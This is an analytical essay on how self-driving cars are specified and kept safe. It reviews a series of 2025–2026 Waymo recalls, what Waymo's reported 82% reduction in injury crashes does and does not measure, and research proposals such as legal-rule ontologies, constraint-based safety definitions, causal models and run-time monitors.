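Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In a post quoted by SFist (2026), one passenger wrote that the car "sped up to highway speeds through construction trucks" while police chased it.

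Waymo stopped freeway driving again the next day. In the resulting recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the May entries to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". These are different kinds of failure. If a car recognised the cones but treated some other hazard as more important, its rules had the same type of flaw as in the school-bus case. If it did not recognise the construction zone, it failed to do something its designers surely wanted. The "and/or" wording leaves open how many of the seven cars had each problem. According to Waymo, the Phoenix cars did not recognise the signs.

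The software update addressed both explanations and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Every driverless car had it by 29 June. Public freeway rides restarted in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

The problem came back about two months later. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recorded eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, points out that the last three came after Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates an entry by three cars on Route 101 to 5 November, which may be a separate event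 or the 9 November one with a wrong date.

In another incident, a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The public reports do not explain why. Waymo may never have specified what its cars should do in a rolling police roadblock, or the car may have failed to recognise one.

On 11 November, California's DMV began barring Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV acted because of "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes this as the second such halt of 2026. On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall covering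 4,488 cars, and it was still working on a remedy at the end of the month. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the incursions into closed lanes.

### Flooded roads, hand signals and a child

Waymo's flood recall concerns a hazard that the car had detected. On 20 April 2026, an empty car came to an impassable flooded section of a 40 mph road, detected that the water might be too deep, and drove on at reduced speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the cars "may slow but not stop" for such water on faster roads. The response was probably badly specified, as in Czarnecki and Kuwajima's vehicle-level example, where engineers specify too little braking. Waymo did not publish the requirement, so a planning error remains possible.

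The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. ISO 21448 allows such restrictions of the ODD. NHTSA listed the permanent remedy as still under development when it acknowledged the recall.

The second recall of 19 November 2026 concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, then something blocked its view of the officer and a collision followed. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to remain stopped.

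This case comes closest to a situation that nobody foresaw. Hand signals are in every driving manual, but a team could easily specify how to respond to an officer without specifying how long an instruction lasts once the officer is out of sight. Waymo may also have had such a rule, and the software failed to keep track of the instruction. It is unclear from news accounts of the recall which happened.

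In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA, which opened an investigation, the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. The case closely resembles the example of the pedestrian between parked vehicles, and for the same reason nobody can yet say whether 17 mph was an acceptable specification.

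### Which kind of failure is most common?

| Case | Most likely kind of failure | Time from first known event to fix | Did it happen again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, pedestrian under the car | Behaviour not shown, probably with a gap in the rule | 5 weeks | Driverless service never resumed |
| School buses, 2025 | Known rule badly specified | 8 weeks | Yes, at least once with a different cause |
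| Freeway construction, spring 2026 | Mixed or unclear | 11 weeks | Yes, from October |
| Closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | Unclear | No fix by 30 November | Three entries followed an update |
| Flooded roads | Probably a known hazard with a badly specified response | Restricted the same day, permanent fix pending | Not established |
| Officer's hand signals | Possibly unforeseen | Fixed by 6 November 2026 | Not established |

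Most of these failures involved things engineers already knew about, which is evidence against the idea that the gap in specifications consists mainly of unknown scenarios. But recalls are a biased sample, which weakens this evidence. A school district can count illegal passes because a statute defines them, and a highway department knows which lanes it has closed. If a robotaxi causes harm in a situation that no rule covers, people may not report it as a defect.

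In Austin, a self-driving vehicle blocked an ambulance during the response to a shooting (Texas Tribune, 2026), a real case similar to the imagined one of a cautious car blocking an ambulance. None of the recalls above deals with blocked ambulances.

In the school-bus case, and perhaps the May construction case, each requirement made sense separately, but the danger came from how the car ranked them. Collecting more road scenes would not necessarily reveal such a conflict, but engineers could look for it directly by asking, for every pair of rules, which should take priority and whether a software update can change that.

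### What the 82% figure measures

Waymo's analysis of those 270 million miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, Fortune reported in November 2026. Waymo also claims 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers. Waymo has driven far enough that chance is unlikely to explain differences this large.

In the versions of this analysis that it has explained publicly, Waymo counts crashes from the reports it must send to NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault, and divides the total by the distance driven. The crash rate for human drivers comes from police records for the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo adjusts that rate for where in each city its cars drive and for injury crashes that people never report to the police.

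The last adjustment raises the human crash rate and so makes Waymo look better. NHTSA has estimated that about a third of injury crashes go unreported. If Waymo's adjustment is of that size, dropping it would lower the reduction from 82% to about 73%, so the main result does not depend on it. The choice of comparison probably matters more. The human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. A sober driver in a new car crashes less often than that average, and Waymo's figure does not measure how much safer its cars are than such a driver.

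Deaths are too rare to support a firm conclusion. At the US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be involved in only about three deaths over this distance.

Waymo's analysis is limited as evidence about specifications mainly because it counts crashes. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the total. Even a real increase in danger could have little effect on the average. Waymo's cars drove about 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known school-bus event and the end of the fix, or 6% of the distance in the analysis. If injury crashes had doubled during those weeks, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 81%. The analysis ended before the closed-lane entries of autumn 2026.

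### Does a good average excuse a repeated violation?

Waymo's defenders can argue that the company is finding and fixing problems much as ISO 21448 intends. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus behaviour in its 2025 recall, and its sensors could still detect children while a car was passing a bus. It installed the fix on more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks, whereas every new human driver has to learn the rule separately. The bus in Austin on 12 January shows how often people break that rule. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, and presented the recall as part of holding the company to a high standard. If robotaxis prevent that many injuries, keeping them off the road until they handle every rule perfectly would leave more people hurt.

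The opposing argument is that people outside Waymo found several of the problems. A news report prompted the federal school-bus investigation, the district found the violations in its own recordings, and a passenger was in a car when it drove through a construction site. Waymo's monitoring found some events, but only after the cars were already driving among the public. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the Austin school district's police, told the Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, while "the Waymos were not learning". Shared software also spreads mistakes quickly. Seven cars entered closed lanes on the same day in May, which seven unconnected human drivers would be unlikely to do.

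The favourable reading is stronger on injuries so far, since nothing in the recalls overturns a difference as large as 82%. The record is weaker evidence that the loop closes gaps. Waymo knew about the problems with school buses and construction zones, had engineers working on both, and announced fixes for both, but violations of the same rules continued. A company can have a low injury rate because its cars brake early and have no drunk drivers, even if its process for correcting rules works poorly.

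Whether repeated violations are acceptable when few people get hurt depends partly on what "safe" should mean, and some researchers want to widen the definition. Judging whether the school-bus fix worked is simpler because it only requires counts. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Dividing violations by encounters, before and after the fix, would show whether the violation rate fell or the fleet merely met more buses. But outsiders cannot calculate this rate because NHTSA's public summary of the 2026 query marks the total number of incidents as confidential.

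## What do researchers propose besides more discovery?

Searching for unknown scenarios would have done little to prevent Waymo cars from passing stopped school buses, because the law already prohibited it. Researchers have proposed several other remedies. Some would change how engineers write specifications or what they count as unsafe. Others are meant to limit the damage from gaps that remain in the specification.

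### Specifying behaviour before design

Koopman has argued that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the V-shaped development process in which engineers test each part of a system against its written requirements. Nolte and colleagues reply that machine learning is only part of the problem, and that the root cause is the open world. A car on public roads will meet situations that its developers did not foresee, whether its software is a neural network or hand-written rules.

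They therefore want engineers to settle what the car should do before they analyse any AI component. The procedure comes from systems engineering:

1. Engineers collect the needs of everyone with a stake in the car's behaviour, from sources such as laws, standards and public expectations, and turn them into requirements.
2. They define use cases, such as passing parked vehicles, and list what the car must interact with in each. The list helps to define the ODD and tells the AI team which labels its data must include.
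3. They work through scenarios, look for hazards in the car's behaviour and specify which manoeuvres it should perform. They can leave open whether a broken part, a weak sensor, a learned model or a missing requirement would cause the hazard.
4. They define the abilities the car needs and how well it must perform them. One industry list includes responding to vulnerable road users. For the pedestrian between parked vehicles, Nolte and colleagues extend this to road users who are hidden.

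One hazard analysis can then serve as the starting point for ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800. The procedure might also have helped the invented team that forgot about deer, because the team would probably have found the deer warning sign while going through the traffic code in the first step.

### A German crossing rule as a requirement

In *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, Salem, Nolte and colleagues try this on Section 26 of the German road traffic regulation. When a pedestrian foreseeably intends to use a marked crossing, drivers must approach at moderate speed and stop if necessary to let them cross.

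No sensor measures a "foreseeable intention", so the researchers assume that a pedestrian near the crossing intends to use it. They divide the area around the car into a grid of zones and write rules that a program can apply to a description of a scene. In simplified form:

- If the crossing's road markings are in a zone ahead of the car, the car must register them.
- If there are markings and a blue crossing sign, and the car is near them, there is a valid crossing.
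- If there is a valid crossing and a pedestrian near it, the pedestrian intends to cross.
- If a pedestrian intends to cross, the car stays in its lane and stops.

Under the program's rules, the car had to stop for a pedestrian right beside the crossing. The researchers then moved the pedestrian to the pavement between the car and the crossing. This zone did not count as near the crossing, so the rules had the car continue at its desired speed. In this scenario, the pedestrian steps onto the road from there and the car hits them.

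The researchers found an insufficiency of specification without any driving. Their analysis, which followed the usual steps of German legal reasoning, treated the pedestrian as near the crossing in both scenes and required the car to stop in both. The gap appeared only when they encoded "near" as a position in a grid. The program could not detect the gap because it checks whether the rules contradict each other, and the faulty rules were consistent.

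To repair the specification, the researchers removed the condition on where the pedestrian stands. Some German court decisions support this change because they allowed pedestrians to cross outside the markings. But the car now stops for everyone on the pavement close to a crossing, including someone only waiting for a friend. The researchers suggest that a later version should also consider the pedestrian's posture.

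### Are traffic laws too vague to specify behaviour?

The main objection to starting from the law is that legislators wrote it for people, who fill in what it leaves out. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that legal duties vary with the scenario and the jurisdiction, and that whether a left turn is legal may depend on signals, road markings and right-of-way rules together. Most research has formalised only part of the traffic code, such as the rules for highways, according to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025). That survey also raises the question of how to guarantee the right behaviour in a rare situation where several obscure rules interact.

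Language models may speed up the translation. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) describes a system that turns the raw text of traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. The system was designed to avoid a weakness of earlier approaches, in which models often produced incomplete logic unless people simplified the text first. However, even a perfect translation would not resolve vagueness in the original rule.

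Salem and colleagues accept that the law is vague, and consider some of the vagueness useful because it lets courts adapt the law to new circumstances. They object to translating statutes directly into formulas, because the translator has to make assumptions that the formulas don't show. Instead, they keep the general duty separate from the behaviour they derive for a particular scenario, and record the assumptions that connect the two. This does not guarantee that the car obeys the law, but if it misbehaves, an engineer can trace the behaviour back to an assumption, such as one about pedestrians near crossings, and correct it.

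This works well for vagueness but less well for conflicts, because someone has to rank two duties when they clash, as the school-bus case showed. Salem and colleagues discuss a method called rulebooks, which gives each rule a rank and a measure of how badly a plan violates it. The car follows the plan that does best under this ranking. They point out that the right ranking can depend on the situation, so engineers also have to document the assumptions behind it.

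It is also unclear how well the approach scales. The worked example covers one section of the law and two scenes, which the researchers modelled by hand. An error in a hand-built scene can go unnoticed, because the program works only with what the engineers entered.

### Widening the definition of safety

Koopman and Widen point out that the ISO definition of risk covers only injury to people, so a car that breaks the law without hurting anyone may count as safe. They propose treating safety as meeting a set of constraints instead of minimising risk. A safety constraint is "a limitation imposed on risk or other aspects of the system" by stakeholder requirements.

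| Concept | ISO 26262 | Koopman and Widen's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What can go wrong | Harm: physical injury or damage to people | Loss: any adverse outcome, including damage to property, the environment or society |
| Risk | Probability and severity of harm | Probability of a loss or pattern of losses, and how much the consequences matter to stakeholders |
| What is acceptable | Risk that is not unreasonable by society's moral concepts | Meeting all safety constraints, as a safety case shows |
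| What a safety case must show | Functional safety | That the system meets a comprehensive set of safety constraints |

The absence of unreasonable risk can remain one of the constraints, so a car that meets it could still fail the new test.

One of their examples is a driving automation system that its manufacturer had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. If a study found that this reduced rear-end collisions and so improved safety overall, the feature could pass under a narrow reading of the ISO definitions, because fewer people would get hurt. Under the proposed definitions, it would fail regardless of the injury figures, as long as obeying traffic law is one of the constraints.

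The existing definitions may already leave room for this judgement, since "unreasonable" refers to society's moral concepts. In the real case, the manufacturer recalled the feature as a safety defect, and NHTSA's test for a defect is also whether it poses an unreasonable risk. But Koopman and Widen argue that companies have an incentive to choose whichever reading of the word makes compliance cheapest. This seems right, because developers write the specification long before a regulator sees the car.

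*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* suggests a smaller change: keeping the definition of risk but letting "harm" include violations of values such as legality or mobility. A developer could then weigh the illegality of a rolling stop against the injuries it prevents and might still keep the feature, whereas treating legality as a constraint would rule the feature out no matter how many injuries it prevented.

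Constraints also suit questions of fairness. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 100 people died before, including 20 pedestrians, 50 would die now, including 40 pedestrians. A comparison of totals would favour the technology, but a limit on pedestrian deaths would rule it out. They also give a real example from San Francisco, where the fire department reported 74 robotaxi incidents, 11 of them in the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. They note that the district is also one of the country's busiest areas for emergency calls, which may explain part of the concentration.

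Strict constraints need exceptions. Koopman and Widen themselves mention that drivers sometimes have to depart from normal road use to let an emergency vehicle through. A car that treated every traffic rule as absolute might block a fire engine because the only free space was across a solid line. Someone has to write the exceptions, and the list of constraints can have gaps like any other specification.

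They partly concede this. Some requirements may not exist yet, such as those from future court decisions, and they consider it unreasonable to expect designers to assess every such risk in advance. Their definition of safety engineering therefore includes feedback from the field throughout the system's life. They offer the definitions as a starting point for discussion. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, have since adopted the idea of managing risk by enforcing constraints and apply it to complex systems of any kind.

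### Modelling causes

*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) examines why arguments for the safety of AI-based autonomous systems remain uncertain, and draws on current research to identify extensions to conventional safety assurance methods. Burton led the development of ISO/PAS 8800, according to a profile by AcademicJobs.

The paper acknowledges gaps that engineers must close before AI-based systems can reach integrity comparable to that of conventional safety-critical systems. It proposes combining the extensions in one framework, which "may go some way to reducing" these gaps.

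One way to reduce the uncertainty is to build a causal model, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. To see why this can help, suppose a tenth of a car's driving is at dusk and the rest is by day. Deer step onto the road once every 100,000 km by day and once every 10,000 km at dusk. The detector misses 1% of deer by day and 20% at dusk.

An engineer who uses averages over all driving will find 1.9 deer per 100,000 km and a miss rate of 2.9%, which multiply to one missed deer every 1.8 million km. The detector actually misses one every 480,000 km, almost four times as often, because deer are more common at dusk and the detector misses a larger share of them then. A diagram with arrows from dusk to both effects would show the engineer that the two rates need to be multiplied separately for day and dusk.

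*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) describes a way to model the conditions under which a system can operate safely. The models combine fixed constraints, probabilities and causes in a form that both people and machines can check. Engineers can use them to analyse hazards, derive requirements and monitor the system in use. Zou and colleagues illustrate the method with automated driving and present it as a way to close the semantic gap.

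The clearest worked example comes from a different industry. Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, held three workshops with two Siemens engineers on a device that detects cooling faults in electric motors. The group drew a diagram of what affects the device's sensors and derived requirements from it. For example:

- A damaged fan can make the motor vibrate without causing a cooling fault. The training data must include such cases, and the model must not rely on vibration alone.
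- The motor's surface also gets warmer in a warm room. The data must therefore cover different room temperatures, which requires an additional sensor.

Engineers can also use the diagram to check their assumptions while the device is in use. Vibration and room temperature should be unrelated, so if they start to rise and fall together, one of the engineers' assumptions about the surroundings may no longer hold, even if each reading looks normal on its own.

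The method does not prevent new gaps, however. One derived requirement is that the model accept "temperature, magnetic flux, and vibration" as inputs, but it does not specify whether "temperature" includes room temperature. A team that supplied only the surface temperature would meet the requirement as written, but its model would be less able to distinguish an overheating motor from a warm room.

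Heyn and colleagues themselves raise the larger objection that nobody yet knows how to tell when a causal diagram contains enough. A diagram can leave out deer as easily as a list of scenarios can. The best available answer is that reviewers can criticise an explicit diagram, and evidence from the field can show that it is wrong. Causal models are therefore more useful for correcting a known assumption than for finding a cause that nobody has considered.

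### Revising the safety argument after release

When any of these models becomes outdated, the safety argument needs revision too. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing it into separate arguments about the vehicle, the development process, compliance with standards and laws, the context, and the soundness of the reasoning. If electric scooters appeared in a city, for instance, a team could start with the argument about context and look for the claims about the vehicle that depend on it.

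*Agiler Lebenszyklusprozess für die modellbasierte Gewährleistung der Betriebssicherheit hochautomatisierter Fahrfunktionen* (Erz, 2026), a dissertation that Burton co-examined, proposes a model-based, agile life-cycle process, one that works in short, repeated cycles, for keeping highly automated driving safe in operation. ISO 21448 already requires monitoring after release, so the process could help by connecting what a manufacturer learns to the models and rules it has to change. For a driving policy, that could mean changing which of two duties takes priority once the cars' behaviour shows that the order is wrong.

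Frequent revision has a cost, however, because each change to the software weakens the evidence from earlier driving.

### Restricting the ODD

A manufacturer can also let the car drive in fewer places. BMW's traffic-jam system, for example, works only on motorways, so it rarely has to deal with pedestrians stepping out between parked vans.

In *Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf*, a handbook chapter on designing automated vehicles, Graubohm and Maurer (2024) argue that developers should disclose the risk that remains even when a vehicle is restricted to certain settings, so that the public can debate how much to accept. Restrictions can lower the risk but not remove it, because, they warn, even a very restricted setting contains an unlimited number of distinguishable situations. Other road users may also behave differently around driverless cars than they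 do today, so experience with ordinary traffic may not carry over.

A restriction works only if the car follows it. With most machines, the operator is responsible for this, as when a pilot is supposed to avoid extreme weather. A driverless car has to recognise for itself that it is leaving its ODD, and Koopman and Widen point out that this can happen suddenly, as when heavy rain falls on a day with a sunny forecast. Their definition of a safety case therefore isn't limited to a defined environment. Under it, the car must respond acceptably wherever it is, even if it can only stop driving.

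### What a run-time monitor can and cannot detect

A run-time monitor checks the car's situation while it drives. One common type measures how much an input differs from the training data and triggers a fallback, such as a safe stop, when the difference exceeds a threshold. SMIRK's anomaly detector is an example, although it responded by rejecting the image. For end-to-end driving models, *UniSTPA* proposes a monitor with a tiered response, so the car can react differently to different problems.

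Setting the threshold is difficult. *UniSTPA* lists an overly lenient threshold as a hazard because the car then continues in unsuitable conditions. But a strict threshold causes many false alarms. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is truly unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 95% of these but also raises an alarm in 0.1% of familiar situations. In 10,000 situations, it will raise about one correct alarm and ten false ones. If the car stopped at every alarm, more than nine in ten stops would be unnecessary.

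The monitor can also miss something new when the car misclassifies it as something familiar. For example, Koopman and Widen note that a car might classify the yellow tape around an emergency scene as a harmless piece of plastic. If the training data never captured the relevant difference, the monitor may not detect the error.

No threshold helps when the car recognises the situation correctly but has a wrong requirement for it. Stopped school buses are common in American traffic, and a car may have been trained on thousands of them. If its rules put clearing the way above staying stopped, it will drive past the bus without any alarm. The same goes for a car that correctly detects a stationary vehicle at 75 mph but is instructed not to brake for it. Monitoring familiarity therefore mainly addresses unforeseen situations, while several of the robotaxi failures seem to have involved familiar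 ones.

A different kind of monitor could check the car's behaviour against a rule, such as never driving past a school bus with its stop arm out. This can catch a planning error if someone has written the rule correctly and given it priority over the planner's other goals. However, such a rule can have gaps, as a test oracle can.

### When stopping is the hazard

A car that stops when it is uncertain can move the danger to someone else. San Francisco's fire department made 74 reports of robotaxis interfering with emergency work. Koopman and Widen explain that such interference often involves no dangerous movement, and that a car may have stopped because it could not handle a situation safely. The incidents delayed crews and took up their attention, though nobody showed definitively that any incident had harmed a person.

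Many cars can also stop at once, because cars that share software and a network share the conditions that trigger a fallback. In one case, a concert overloaded the mobile phone network, and robotaxis stopped on a street unrelated to the event. Koopman and Widen ask what would happen after an earthquake, when rescue vehicles would need clear streets.

Engineers can improve the fallback. Koopman and Widen suggest that a car should leave the travel lanes whenever a fire engine with its lights and siren on is nearby, even if the car calculates no risk of a collision. Cars could also avoid a street where another robotaxi is stuck. These rules would probably help, but a fallback that needs them is itself a driving task, which may have its own insufficiencies of specification.

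### Can anyone write down safe behaviour in advance?

The researchers largely agree that testing alone is not enough, that developers should make their assumptions explicit, and that cars will need monitoring and updates after release. Nolte and colleagues add that in severe cases a manufacturer should ground its fleet until it has resolved the problem. The researchers disagree about how much of a car's behaviour anyone can specify beforehand.

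Salem and colleagues are the most optimistic about specification. They consider a consistent and closed set of requirements possible for a fixed set of scenarios. But they expect some insufficiencies to remain because the real world is not limited to a fixed set, and they say developers can reduce the resulting risk but not eliminate it. Koopman and Widen doubt that developers can identify enough scenarios before release, and rely more on general constraints that apply even in situations nobody has described.

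General constraints cover more cases than rules written for specific scenarios. "Do not obstruct emergency services" applies to an ambulance at roadworks even if no engineer has imagined that scene. But the car still needs a definition of obstruction and rules for where it may move instead, which Salem and colleagues want developers to write down. The two approaches could therefore work together, with constraints from outside the company used to check its scenario-specific rules.

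The disagreement matters less for a stopped school bus, where the law is clear and engineers mainly have to get the priorities right. It matters more for a deer that nobody has listed, because a constraint against hitting large obstacles would cover it and a list of road users would not. Neither approach determines how fast a car should pass a parked van. A team could use Salem and colleagues' approach to document the speed it chose and why, or Koopman and Widen's to turn a speed limit into a constraint, but stakeholders would first have to agree on the limit.
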